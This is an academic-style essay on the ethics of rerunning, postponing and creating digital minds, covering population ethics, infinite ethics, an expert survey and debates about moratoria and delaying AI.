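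*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* discusses counting basic computations instead, which avoids questions about identity. By that measure, the rerun doubles the count. But computations can also be hard to separate. Shiller (2025) points out in *How many digital minds can dance on the streaming multiprocessors* that clusters of computer chips often interweave the computations for many different chat responses, and it isn't clear what this would mean for consciousness. Alice's two runs happen a century apart, so they are at least easy to distinguish physically.

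### Lives that are almost the same

Kent thinks our view of an exact rerun should extend to nearly identical lives. Suppose a glitch in 2130 briefly changes the shade of one pixel in Alice's visual field and has no further effects. If an exact rerun would have added nothing, it would be very odd for this slightly altered one to add the full 10. Kent infers that it can add very little.

The glitch is a problem for anyone who bases futility on Unification, because the two runs no longer contain identical experiences and so it seems there must be two streams. A unificationist could reply that only the altered moment is new. But Kent also imagines a slight change in how red looks throughout a life. Every moment that involves red is then new, although the life as a whole is hardly more different than it was with the glitch.

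A theory on which each additional similar life adds less value handles this more smoothly. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft by philosopher William MacAskill based on joint work with Christian Tarsney, starts from the judgement that a world of varied, excellent lives is better than one filled with copies of the best of them. It represents possible kinds of experience as points in a space, with similar kinds close together. Welfare at one point also counts, to a lesser degree, towards nearby points. Each region's contribution to the value of the world rises with the welfare there, but ever more slowly, and never passes a limit.

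Suppose the region around Alice's life has a limit of 1,000 units, and that a total welfare of *W* there contributes

1,000 × *W* ÷ (*W* + 1,000)

The first run of Alice adds about 9.90 and the second about 9.71, or 98% as much. After a thousand runs, another would add only about 0.08. The limit in this example is illustrative, and Forethought suggests that getting even halfway to the real one might take trillions of trillions of trillions of copies. In a second post on *The Saturation View*, MacAskill says that an exact copy, or one with a single colour slightly changed, adds almost as much as the original. A single rerun of Alice is therefore nearly as good as a new life, so its value is much closer to full value than to the 15 in the table.

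Elliott Thornley objects to the theory on the grounds that replacing copies of the best life with more varied lives makes some people worse off and benefits nobody. MacAskill answers that the variety is valuable in itself, as art or nature might be. He regards suffering as the hardest problem for the theory. If there is also a limit to how bad suffering can make a world, then adding more suffering of a similar kind to a world that already contains enough of it is hardly bad at all.

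Kent is wary of applying such ideas to people. A measure of similarity might imply that some groups of existing people are worth less than others because their lives are more alike, and he warns that people could use this to dehumanise groups they dislike. He thinks any two human lives today are plausibly too different for this problem to arise, but he is less sure about worker ants. Digital minds could be far more alike than ants are.

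### The date of the other run

On all of these views, the value of the runs doesn't depend on when they happen. If two runs are worth 15 together, they are worth 15 whether they start in 2030 and 2130 or at the same moment on different machines. The rerun adds only 5 because the other run exists at some time, no matter when. Forethought says explicitly that the order of lives in time makes no difference on its view.

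A future run therefore reduces the value of another run as much as a past one does. Suppose Alice has never run, but a run in 2130 is certain. An engineer considering an additional run in 2030 should value it at 5, not 10, just as her successor would value the 2130 run at 5 if the 2030 run had already happened. On the futility view, the 2030 run would add nothing.

In practice the two situations differ, because plans can fail. If the run in 2130 has an 80% chance of happening, the early run has an expected value of 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 10 = 6 on the middle view, and 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 10 = 2 on futility. The engineer therefore has more reason to run Alice now than her successor will have to run Alice again, but only because the later run is still uncertain, while the successor will know that the early run happened.

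### Whether the first run takes the credit

Many people will still feel that the first run is the real thing and the second is a repeat. Someone could turn this into a rule that the first run always counts in full and only later ones count for less. For identical runs, the rule doesn't change the total, since 10 + 5 is 15 whichever run gets the 10. It matters when the runs differ slightly. Suppose one version of Alice's life includes occasional headaches and is worth 9, a corrected version is worth 10, and whichever comes later counts for half. The total is then 14.5 if the corrected version runs first and 14 if it runs second.

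| Order | Later run counts for half | Later run counts for nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Headaches first | 9 + 5 = 14 | 9 |
| Corrected version first | 10 + 4.5 = 14.5 | 10 |

An engineer who expects to run both versions would then have a reason to wait until the corrected one is ready.

Forethought's examples don't clearly support such a rule, because both differ from Alice's case. Michelangelo's *David* has more value than its replicas, but a replica is a copy of the statue, whereas the second run of Alice isn't a copy of the first. Both runs come from the same program, more like two performances of a play. Reaching the South Pole was a greater achievement the first time than the thousandth because being first was part of the achievement, but being first isn't part of Alice's happiness.

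Schwitzgebel grants that there may be something special about the first time, but he suggests that later repeats might make the first less valuable by making it less rare. This effect runs both ways, since each of two copies makes the other less rare. The growing block theory gives the rule slightly more support, because in 2030 no second run exists yet. The first run then adds 10 to reality when it happens, and the second adds 5 a century later. This describes how the total builds up, but it doesn't explain why headaches in 2030 should make a better life in 2130 worth less.

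A version of Unification could support the rule directly if only the first run produced any experience. Bostrom thinks it would be very odd if copies elsewhere could switch off a brain's experience. Your own brain might become conscious at 10:32 tonight, when it enters a state that has never occurred anywhere else, and stop being conscious at 10:34, when it enters one that has. A unificationist can avoid this by saying that the single experience belongs equally to both runs, but then the first run gets no more credit for it than the second.

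Relativity also makes the rule harder to apply beyond one planet. Observers can disagree about which of two distant runs of Alice's life came first, and they would then disagree about which run should count in full.

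## Postponing a whole population of digital minds

Running Alice a second time adds to the lives in history, while postponing her only run does not. These two kinds of change are easy to confuse when a developer postpones a whole population, because the delay can also alter how many minds ever live. Suppose a data centre runs digital minds one at a time in a fixed order, starting with mind 1, then mind 2 and so on. Each mind runs for a year, has one unit of welfare and affects no one outside the data centre. The developer can start the series now or in ten years, and how much welfare is lost by waiting depends on when the series ends.

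| When the series ends | Start now | Start ten years later | Effect of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years from now | 1,000 units | 990 units | −10 |
| 1,000 years after it starts | 1,000 units | 1,000 units | 0 |
| Never | Infinite | Infinite | Disputed |

### A fixed end

Suppose an asteroid will destroy the data centre in exactly 1,000 years. If the developer waits ten years, minds 1 to 990 start ten years late but lose nothing. The total falls by ten units because minds 991 to 1,000 never run. If the developer adds a second machine for the last ten years, all 1,000 minds run before the asteroid arrives and the total is 1,000 again, although almost every mind still starts late.

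If each mind had −1 unit instead, waiting would raise the total from −1,000 to −990, because it would prevent ten miserable lives.

Other views in population ethics give different figures even for happy minds. The average value per life over all time is 1 unit on either schedule. On a critical-level view with a level of 0.2, each life adds 0.8, so waiting lowers the total by 8 units. With a level of 1.5, each life subtracts 0.5, so waiting raises it by 5. On a person-affecting view, waiting is worse for nobody, since minds that never run can't be worse off. These views differ on whether ten more lives would make the world better, which is a separate question from whether a life is worth less if it comes later.

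### Astronomical waste

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, makes an argument of this kind about the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours. He estimates that it contains 10¹³ stars and that advanced technology could get 10⁴² computer operations a second from each one, or 10⁵⁵ in all. If simulating a human brain takes 10¹⁷ operations a second, the supercluster could run 10³⁸ minds at once. If each life lasts a century, every century of delay in colonising the supercluster means about 10³⁸ fewer lives, or roughly 10²⁹ a second. Bostrom also calculates that with ten billion biological humans around each star instead of digital minds, the loss would still be more than 10¹³ lives a second.

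This is a fixed-end argument because stars burn their fuel whether or not anyone uses the light. If a civilisation could stop them from burning until it was ready, it would lose far less by waiting a century. Bostrom assumes that the lives would be worth living and that we should add them up without discounting later ones, so his argument doesn't depend on the date mattering in itself. If the lives would be miserable, the same figures would measure the misery that each second of delay prevents.

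An entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, also called *Astronomical waste*, notes that writers often use the phrase for the loss from never expanding into space, for instance through extinction, whereas Bostrom uses it for the loss from expanding later. But he thinks the risk of never expanding matters far more. Galaxies last for billions of years, so reducing existential risk (the risk that a catastrophe ends intelligent life from Earth or permanently cripples its potential) by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years. He concludes that utilitarians should put safety before speed.

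The developer with the asteroid could face a small version of this choice. If her series has a 90% chance of success starting now, its expected value is 0.90 × 1,000 = 900 units. If waiting ten years would raise the chance to 91%, the expected value would be 0.91 × 990 = 900.9 units, so she should wait.

### An end that moves with the start

Now suppose there is no asteroid, and the data centre runs on a battery that holds enough energy for 1,000 years and never loses charge. Waiting ten years, or even a million, delays every mind but removes none, so the total stays at 1,000 minds. Since the delay only moves these lives in time, anyone who thinks that moving a single life in time leaves value unchanged should think the same about moving all of them.

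In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord mentions the suggestion that an advanced civilisation might gather resources early and use them much later, when it could use energy more efficiently. If waiting allowed the battery to run 2,000 minds instead of 1,000, the later start would be better on the total view, again because there would be more lives.

Ord's main aim is to compare different ways of changing humanity's future. He draws a curve whose height, *v*(*t*), is the value that humanity produces per year at time *t*. If humanity ends at time τ, the value of its future is the area under the curve from now until then:

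*V* = ∫₀^τ *v*(*t*) d*t*

This works only if we can assign each bit of value to a time and add the bits up. The total and critical-level views allow that, and so does an average view that adds up the average at each moment, but a view that averages over everyone who ever lives does not.

An advancement shifts the rest of the curve earlier by a short interval, δ*t*. Ord divides the area into slices. Slice A is the value of the interval that the advancement skips, and B is the rest of the original future. Slice C is what would have come just after the original end if humanity had survived a little longer. The original future is worth A + B. If the end stays fixed, the advanced future is worth B + C, so the change is C − A. If the end moves too, the advanced future is worth only B, so the change is −A. When the curve is fairly flat over such short intervals, each slice is close to a rectangle,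 which gives two simple formulas for the change in value:

- Fixed end: δ*V* ≈ (*v*(τ) − *v*(0)) × δ*t*
- Moving end: δ*V* ≈ −*v*(0) × δ*t*

Suppose humanity produces 1 unit of value a year now and will produce 5 a year just before it ends. If the end date is fixed, advancing all progress by one year gains 4 units, because a year at the final level replaces a year at the present one. If the end also comes a year earlier, the advance loses the 1 unit from the skipped year. Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), which presents the same idea for a wider audience, compares this loss to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps getting better, so that the listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one fewer good song.

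So progress in general could be good or bad, depending on what eventually ends humanity. The sun burning out or an asteroid impact would be a fixed end, while a war fought with weapons that progress had made possible would be a moving one. Ord doesn't say which is more likely. With the figures above, if the chance of a moving end is *p*, the expected gain from advancing progress by a year is 4 × (1 − *p*) − *p*, or 4 − 5*p*, which is positive as long as *p* is below 80%.

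A delay is an advancement with a negative δ*t*. The data centre is empty while the developer waits, so *v*(0) is 0, and the data centre will be producing 1 unit a year when it ends. Waiting ten years therefore changes the value by (1 − 0) × (−10) = −10 units with the asteroid and by 0 with the battery, as in the table.

Unlike advancing all progress, starting the data centre early never loses value on these formulas if its minds are happy, because the years it skips are empty. If starting it early also brought humanity's end closer, the loss would fall on other people.

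Forethought points out that pure time preference can hide the question of when things end. For example, for our planner who discounts at 1% a year, a ten-year delay reduces value by about 9.57 units in the asteroid case. In the battery case, the last ten minds still run, but a thousand years from now, when their lives count for about 0.0005 units altogether. She therefore sees almost no difference between ten minds never living and a thousand minds living a little later.

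### Comparing years and comparing minds

Now suppose that the series never ends, and that the developer can start it now or a year from now.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start now | Mind 1 | Mind 2 | Mind 3 | Mind 4 | … |
| Start a year later | – | Mind 1 | Mind 2 | Mind 3 | … |

The early start gives yearly welfare of 1, 1, 1, 1, … and the late start gives 0, 1, 1, 1, …. Both totals are infinite, so comparing them doesn't help. But after any number of years, *n*, the early start has produced *n* units and the late start *n* − 1. Under the overtaking criterion, which economists associate with Carl Christian von Weizsäcker, one stream is better than another if its running total stays ahead from some year onwards, so the early start is better.

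If we compare the schedules mind by mind, we find no difference. Every mind that runs on one schedule also runs on the other, and each has 1 unit either way. The 0 in the late stream is an empty year, not a mind with no welfare. (If it stood for a mind whose life was worth nothing, someone would be worse off, and both comparisons would favour the early start.)

The two finite cases help explain the disagreement. If we keep delaying the asteroid, the early start stays one unit ahead, but if we keep enlarging the battery, the two starts stay tied. Both cases approach an endless one, so thinking of infinity as a very long finite time doesn't tell us which verdict to keep. With the battery, an early start gains a year at the beginning but loses one at the end. An endless series has no end, so the later loss never happens. Forethought finds this kind of reasoning troublingly similar to a Ponzi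 scheme, in which the debt never comes due.

In 1997, the philosophers Peter Vallentyne and Shelly Kagan proposed rules for comparing infinite amounts of value spread across "locations", which could be times or people. One of their rules, which works even if the locations have no natural order, counts an outcome as better if any finite set of locations can be expanded into a larger finite set in which that outcome has more total value, and still has more however many locations we add. If the locations are years, the early start is better by 1 once the set includes year 1, but if they are minds, the difference is always 0. The disagreement about the developer's choice therefore comes from counting years at all, not from their order.

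Bostrom set infinite populations aside in *Astronomical Waste* but discussed them in a later paper, "Infinite Ethics". One approach he considers uses hyperreal numbers, which include infinite numbers of different sizes that can be added and subtracted like ordinary numbers. If the early start's running total of 1, 2, 3, … has the infinite value ω, then the later start's total of 0, 1, 2, … has the value ω − 1, so the early start is better by exactly one unit. But this result depends on adding up value year by year, because both schedules come to ω if we add it up mind by mind.

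### Which comparison to trust

Suppose the delay would benefit mind 1 slightly, giving it 1.5 units instead of 1. The streams are now 1, 1, 1, 1, … and 0, 1.5, 1, 1, …. From year 2 onwards, the early start's running total is always half a unit higher, so the overtaking criterion still favours it, although waiting is better for mind 1 and worse for nobody. The criterion can favour the early start even when every mind would gain from waiting. If the first gains a quarter of a unit, the second an eighth, the third a sixteenth and so on, the gains never add up to more than half a unit, so the early start's total stays higher at every date even though starting early is worse for every mind.

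Askell (2018), in *Pareto Principles in Infinite Ethics*, defends the Pareto principle for people in infinite worlds against rules that compare regions of space and time. In one case she discusses, the sphere of suffering, infinitely many immortal people are spread through space, all of them happy at first. A sphere forms around one of them and grows for ever, and everyone inside it suffers. At any moment, only finitely many people are suffering and infinitely many are happy, but each person is happy for a finite time and then suffers for ever. This world looks wonderful if we compare moments but terrible if we compare lives, and it is hard to see how it could be good if it is terrible for everyone.

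Comparing lives can also, surprisingly, give no reason to prefer a mostly happy future to a mostly miserable one. Suppose the developer has infinitely many stored programs that will produce happy minds with 1 unit each, and infinitely many that will produce miserable minds with −1, and she must run all of them eventually. She could run 99 happy minds for every miserable one, or 99 miserable minds for every happy one. Every mind lives on either schedule and is equally well off on both, so comparing lives gives no reason to prefer the first schedule, even though nearly every year is happy on the first and miserable on the second.

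Many people will think the first schedule is obviously better. They may be imagining that it will stop one day, in which case it would be better, because more happy minds and fewer miserable ones would have lived by then. If the schedule never stops, the intuition is less trustworthy but still hard to give up.

Jonsson (2021), in *Infinite utility*, discusses a similar case from Askell, in which a clinic can thaw stored embryos in any order. Jonsson argues that "people at times" are what ultimately matter. A person at a time is whoever is born then, not a particular individual. So we would compare the mind that starts in year 2 on one schedule with whichever mind starts in year 2 on the other. All these pairs match, but on the late schedule nobody starts in year 1. If an additional happy life makes a history better, this proposal favours the early start, as a year-by-year comparison does.

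The proposal is attractive for human generations, since a delay usually changes who is born. It fits stored programs less well, because when exactly the same minds could be run on either date, it is odd to ignore that each would be equally well off.

Jonsson reports that the philosopher Hayden Wilkinson takes the other side and applies the Pareto principle to times. In *Aggregation in an infinite, relativistic universe*, Wilkinson writes that current physics makes an infinitely large universe likely, and argues that relativity creates a further problem of similar severity for theories that add up infinite value. Moment-by-moment comparisons could then depend on whose clock we use, though this hardly matters for one data centre on Earth.

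### Why no score fits every endless stream

Economists often want more than a comparison of two streams. They want a social welfare function, a rule that gives every stream a number so that better streams get higher numbers. They have also tried to combine it with two principles. *Problems and Solutions in Infinite Ethics*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, states them roughly as follows:

- Strong Pareto: a stream is better if at least one generation is better off and none is worse off.
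- Finite equity: rearranging the welfare of finitely many generations leaves the value unchanged.

The second principle covers only finite rearrangements because extending it to infinite ones would contradict Pareto. An example from the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the streams 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, … and 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, …. The first stream is better in the second place and no worse anywhere, so it is better by Pareto. But both contain infinitely many 1s and infinitely many 0s, so we can turn one into the other by rearranging infinitely many places. If such a rearrangement never changed value, the two streams would be equally good.

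In 1965 the economist Peter Diamond showed that even finite equity conflicts with Pareto if we also require continuity, which roughly means that very small changes to every generation's welfare can't make a large difference to the ranking. In *Aggregating Infinite Utility Streams with InterGenerational Equity*, Basu and Mitra (2003) proved that no social welfare function satisfies both Pareto and finite equity, even if it isn't continuous.

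A proof needs only streams of 0s and 1s. Pair each year with a different fraction between 0 and 1, leaving no fraction out. For any real number *r* between 0 and 1, take the stream with a 1 in every year whose fraction is below *r*, and a 0 in every other year. By Pareto, changing one of its 0s to a 1 raises its score, which leaves a gap between the scores of the original and improved streams. For any larger real number *s* in the same range, the corresponding stream has infinitely many additional 1s. Equity lets us move the single improvement to one of those years without changing the score, and Pareto then implies that the stream for *s* scores higher than both streams for *r*. So each real number has its own gap, and no two gaps overlap. Each gap contains a fraction, so there would have to be at least as many fractions as real numbers, which Cantor proved false.

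Discounting gives up equity between generations and, if welfare is bounded, gives every stream a finite score, so someone could take this as an argument for pure time preference. But Ord notes that discounting fails to keep the scores finite if value can grow exponentially. At a discount rate of 1%, a population whose welfare grows by 2% a year still has infinite discounted value.

Another option is to compare streams without giving each one a score. The overtaking criterion does this and satisfies both Pareto and finite equity, but it ranks only some pairs of streams. *On the Impossibility of Representing Infinite Utility Streams* (Crespo, Núñez and Rincón-Zapatero, 2007) shows that no social welfare function can reproduce all the criterion's rankings. The developer doesn't need such a function, because she has only two schedules to compare. So these results don't give her a reason to think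 that an earlier life is worth more.

There is also a choice between comparing years and comparing minds. Economists usually write one number for each generation, and treat the generation as existing whatever its welfare. On this approach, the early start is 1, 1, 1, … and the start a year later is 0, 1, 1, …. The Pareto principle then ranks the early start higher, but only because the approach counts the empty first year as a generation that has lost something.

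### Different minds in an endless future

In practice, a delay would probably change which minds exist. Comparing the outcomes mind by mind then gives no direct answer, and Askell argues that often there is none. She assumes the Pareto principle for people and the transitivity of "at least as good as". She also assumes that we can always swap the individuals in a pair of worlds without changing anything else, and that how two worlds compare doesn't depend on which individuals fill the roles in them. From these four assumptions, she proves that most infinite worlds are incomparable, meaning that neither is at least as good as the other.

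We can illustrate her reasoning with two endless series of minds, A and B, that share no members. A happy mind has 1 unit and an indifferent mind has 0.

| Future | Which minds run | Share of minds that are happy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Series A | Nine in ten |
| 2 | Series B | One in ten |
| 3 | Series B | Nine in ten |
| 4 | Series A | One in ten |

Suppose future 1 is at least as good as future 2. Futures 3 and 4 are the same pair with the individuals swapped, so future 3 is at least as good as future 4. Future 2 has infinitely many happy minds, so we can arrange future 3 so that everyone happy in it is also happy in future 2, while some minds are happy only in future 2. By Pareto, future 2 is then better than future 3. In the same way, we can arrange future 4 so that it is better than future 1. Future 1 would then be better than itself, which is impossible. A similar argument shows that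 future 2 is not at least as good as future 1 either.

If this is right, and welfare varies in this way, replacing one endless series with a different one that starts a century later makes the world neither better nor worse. But the same is then true of replacing a series in which one mind in ten is happy with a different series in which nine in ten are, which is very hard to believe. Askell says that such widespread incomparability creates troubling puzzles about what we may do, though she thinks giving up any of her four assumptions is also highly undesirable.

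Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024), in *Share the Sugar*, give a general reason to doubt that outcomes can be incomparable. They show that if some outcomes are incomparable, two plausible principles about gambles conflict. The first is that a gamble can be better than another only if at least one of its possible outcomes is better than at least one of the other's. The second is that a gamble is better if it gives some people clearly better prospects and everyone else equally good ones. Anyone who accepts Askell's conclusion has to reject one of these principles or a background assumption in the proof.

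Infinite value can also be a problem for the developer whose data centre has a fixed end, because there may be infinitely many lives elsewhere. Askell cites measurements of the curvature of space, which are consistent with an infinite universe, and theories of cosmic inflation on which infinitely many regions contain life. Tarsney and Wilkinson (2023), in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, warn that if the future contains infinite value, many theories seem to imply that no available action is better than any other. For example, if infinitely many happy people live elsewhere, the total value is infinite whether the data centre runs 1,000 minds or 990.

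If we compare regions of space and time, waiting counts as a loss again, because any region large enough to contain the data centre's whole history has ten fewer units if she waits. Comparing minds gives this result only if we also accept that adding happy lives can improve an infinite world. Askell defends principles about adding people. In the version with the battery instead of the asteroid, any such region contains the same 1,000 minds, equally well off, whether or not she waits, so both methods rank the two dates equally.

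## Proposals to wait before creating digital minds

People who propose waiting expect the delay to change how well digital minds live, whereas the developer with the data centre assumed that her minds would be equally well off on any schedule. In 2021 the philosopher Thomas Metzinger called for a worldwide ban until 2050 on research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. He feared that people who understood neither consciousness nor suffering might produce artificial suffering and then copy it on a huge scale.

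In *Provisionally Preventive Digital Minds Governance*, Saad favours preventing the creation of digital minds for now and allowing it once certain conditions hold, rather than on a set date. A date such as 2050 is easy to check, but people might not treat digital minds any better by then.

Saad's reasons for prevention mostly concern how we would treat digital minds today. Our civilisation shows little moral concern for them, so it would probably mistreat them on a large scale. Even people who want to treat them well know too little about their interests, and keeping powerful AI safe might require harming it. Prevention also seems easier to organise than protection, and less likely to provoke political opposition. Nobody knows how the world will look after AI has transformed it, and Saad thinks it better to find out before creating a new kind of being that matters morally. All these reasons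 could weaken with time, so he prefers a provisional ban to a permanent one.

He groups the conditions for ending the ban into four classes. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or outperforms people at almost all economically valuable tasks.)

| Class | Examples |
|---|---|
| Risk reduction | A low risk of mass digital suffering, or of digital minds interfering with AI safety |
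| Technological | Reliable ways to monitor the welfare of digital minds; AGI whose goals match human values |
| Epistemic | Enough evidence about which systems are digital minds and whether their lives would be good |
| Societal | Democratic support; institutions that protect digital minds; international agreements |

Saad hasn't decided which of these conditions to adopt. Some would be hard to state precisely enough for a regulator to apply, and he suggests that the epistemic ones might have to be defined as sufficient agreement among experts. He would also set stricter conditions if lifting the ban would be hard to reverse. The ban might also be lifted because humanity, when deliberating about its long-term future, may need to create some digital minds so that they can take part or so that everyone can learn from them. Unlike the other conditions, this one doesn't depend on a danger having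 passed.

In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) argue that making digital minds safe can conflict with treating them ethically. They imagine a company in 2080 that builds Emma, an emulation based on brain scans of thousands of volunteers. Her mind is at first so fragmented that it resembles dreaming or psychosis. To make her safe, the company uses standard techniques for aligning AI with human values, such as confinement, surveillance and changing her goals. Bradley and Saad argue that aligning a being like Emma could easily wrong her in ten different ways, and conclude that we should delay creating such systems unless and until someone resolves these problems. They don't claim that ethical alignment is impossible, and they concede that avoiding such systems altogether may be unrealistic. Their objections to Emma's treatment would apply equally if she were built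 in 2030.

### What experts expect

Lucius Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025 for *Futures with Digital Minds*. Among them were 18 digital minds researchers, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics, and seven professional forecasters. The survey defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience, and asked only about those with at least roughly a typical human's capacity for welfare. These were the median estimates of the chance that somebody will have created one:

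| By 2025 | By 2030 | By 2040 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5% | 20% | 40% | 50% | 65% | 73% |

Caviola and Saad warn that the sample probably overrepresents people who find digital minds likely or important. Most participants reported some connection to effective altruism, the online forum LessWrong or AI safety. Answers for 2040 also varied by profession, with a median of about 50% among both digital minds researchers and AI specialists, 35% among philosophers and other academics, and 15% among forecasters. With only seven forecasters, the difference is not conclusive, but it is a reason not to rely heavily on the overall figures.

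Participants then had to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040. The median answer was that digital minds would together match the welfare capacity of a thousand humans within one year, a million within two, a billion within five and a trillion within ten. A minority expected far slower growth, so the mean time to reach a billion was 89 years, even leaving out those who answered "never". The assumption favours fast growth, because if someone can create a digital mind that soon, creating more is probably not very hard.

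*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* also arrives at large numbers, but bases them on likely uses of AI and the supply of computer chips. It suggests there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, though a 95% confidence interval would span several orders of magnitude. These figures count systems with observable traits such as stable goals and a coherent personality, and many of those systems might feel nothing.

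Participants in the survey disagreed about whether digital minds would have good lives. They rated the total welfare of digital minds ten years after the first one on a scale from 1 (strongly negative) to 7 (strongly positive). The median was 5 and the mean was 4.4, and about a fifth expected the total to be negative. Optimists said that developers could design digital minds to be happy, and that happy ones might be more productive and easier to sell. Pessimists expected people to treat them as tools, give them monotonous work and train them in ways that hurt.

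Participants agreed more about a moratorium on creating digital minds until 2040. On a scale from 1 (definitely bad) to 7 (definitely good), the median was 5 and the most common answer was 6. Only eight of the 65 people who answered thought it would be bad. However, they were told to ignore whether anyone could enforce the moratorium. Enforcement would be difficult if digital minds arise by accident, because a developer who doesn't realise that a system might be conscious can't knowingly comply with a ban. The median participant expected humans to have created only 37% of early digital minds on purpose.

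### Meeting digital minds early or late

Supporters of a moratorium in the survey mostly wanted time to improve the science of consciousness, design happier minds and build institutions to protect them. They thought people would lose little by waiting, because they could still use AI that isn't conscious. Some hoped the moratorium would also slow AI development generally and leave more time to make it safe.

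Opponents of these proposals worried that waiting would mean creating the first digital minds when computing power is far more plentiful. If developers create digital minds early, there may be few at first, and people can learn from mistakes that affect only those few. After a long ban, developers might suddenly create enormous numbers before anyone has practical experience of looking after them.

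If available computing power doubles every year, developers who wait ten years can run about a thousand times as many minds. For waiting to reduce the total harm from first-year mistakes, preparation would have to cut the harm to each mind by more than 99.9%. *Futures with Digital Minds* cites estimates from the research group Epoch that imply much faster growth, with computing power for training AI rising 4.6-fold a year and the efficiency of algorithms threefold.

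Two things weaken the argument. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* concludes that computing power is unlikely to be what limits the number of digital minds, because demand for them will probably run out first. A thousand times the computing power would not necessarily mean a thousand times as many minds. An early start may also give people very little time to learn on a small scale. If the survey's median forecast is right, digital minds would go from matching a thousand humans to matching a million in about a year, which is less time than most institutions need to learn.

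The date may also affect who creates digital minds. Companies in liberal democracies lead AI development now, but authoritarian states might lead it later. If responsible developers observed a ban, people who ignored it might create the first digital minds. On the other hand, a society that has already made AI safe would less often have to choose between protecting itself and treating digital minds well. Starting later would also reduce the chance of filling data centres with supposedly happy minds that turn out not to be conscious.

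Some participants feared that a temporary moratorium would become permanent, which would be a great loss if digital minds would have good lives. Saad's exit conditions don't remove this danger, because a government that wanted to keep the ban could always say that the evidence was still insufficient. A fixed end date, such as Metzinger's, makes it a little harder to prolong the ban.

### Barnett's objection to delay

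Matthew Barnett, who has written about AI on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to a related case for delaying advanced AI in general. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, he considers three moral perspectives and says that significantly delaying AI for the sake of alignment seems clearly beneficial from only one of them, which gives special importance to the survival of the human species. He finds that perspective uncompelling and has more sympathy for total utilitarianism and for putting people alive today first.

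The usual case for delay relies on Bostrom's argument in *Astronomical Waste* that safety matters far more than speed. Barnett replies that an asteroid strike could leave no civilisation behind, while AIs that replaced us might build one of their own and have lives as valuable as ours. He thinks that anyone who assumes such a replacement would destroy nearly all future value is probably relying on a preference for our own species, which a utilitarian shouldn't have.

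Barnett adds that delay harms people alive now. Suppose that AI has a 2% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that a ten-year pause would halve it. About 68 million people a year would die during the pause. If faster medical progress from AI would have saved all of them, the pause would result in 680 million avoidable deaths, or about 8% of everyone alive, in exchange for a one-percentage-point reduction in the risk of catastrophe. The result depends heavily on the assumption that AI would have saved everyone. If it would have saved only a tenth of them, the avoidable deaths would amount to about 0.8% of the population, and the pause would narrowly pass Barnett's test.

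Barnett's critics reply that AIs might not be conscious, in which case a civilisation of AIs could contain no welfare. He accepts that this would give a utilitarian a consistent reason for delay, but says that people seldom make this argument in detail. Critics also say we share far more values with the next generation of humans than we would with AIs. Barnett answers that developers will train AIs on human data, and that a utilitarian should in any case ask how much welfare there will be rather than whose values prevail.

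Another reply is that we should wait because so much is uncertain, and even a small reduction in the risk of a terrible future is worth a short delay. Barnett thinks uncertainty supports acceleration just as well, since AIs might have better values than ours. But waiting is easier to reverse, because a society that waits can usually still create AIs later, while one that AIs have replaced can't undo the choice. This advantage disappears if a pause is likely to become permanent.

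Barnett's objection largely does not apply to Metzinger and Saad, because they are mainly concerned with what could happen to the digital minds themselves. Barnett accepts that avoiding immense suffering would be a good utilitarian reason for delay. Someone who is more confident that AIs will matter as much as we do also has more reason to worry about how we would treat them.

### Bostrom on the best time for superintelligence

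In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks a question close to Barnett's and considers only the interests of people who already exist. He compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. In his simplest model, people have 40 more years to live without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, because medicine would keep their risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. An immediate launch then raises life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

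In his models, a delay is often best when waiting would make the launch safer, though usually a delay of no more than a few years. In many of them, the best plan is to develop AGI quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it, because safety researchers would learn fastest once they could study the system itself.

Bostrom's paper leaves out most of the considerations that would determine when to create digital minds. He sets aside digital minds with moral status, infinite ethics, and other topics he calls "arcane", although he considers them relevant and important. He also leaves the impersonal view, which counts the welfare of people who may or may not come to exist, for future work. He lists many ways a pause could backfire, including a build-up of unused computing power and a short pause becoming a permanent ban, but says his analysis doesn't by itself imply particular policies.

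His case for speed therefore conflicts with a moratorium on digital minds only if the moratorium would also delay superintelligence. If engineers can build superintelligence that isn't conscious, it could extend existing people's lives while the moratorium lasted. Survey participants were unsure whether anyone could enforce a ban on digital minds alone without slowing AI as a whole.

### Sorting the reasons

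The arguments for and against waiting give four kinds of reason, and some fit under more than one.

| Kind of reason | For waiting | Against waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment or safety | More moral concern, knowledge and protection; less conflict with AI safety | Less practice on a small scale; secret or military development; later cures for people alive now |
| Number of minds | Fewer miserable minds; no sudden population competing for resources | Fewer happy minds if time runs out or the ban becomes permanent |
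| Identity of minds | Happier designs in place of today's; humans and not AIs inherit the future | Minds built now might be more human-like and easier to align |
| Timing itself | Bostrom's discount rate, if AI only lengthens lives | Bostrom's discount rate, if AI also makes life much better |

Most of the reasons for waiting concern treatment or safety. The fear of abundant computing power concerns both treatment and how many minds there would be, because it matters only if there would be more minds and people would treat them badly. Reasons about design often concern both treatment and which minds would exist, since a happier design would probably be a different mind.

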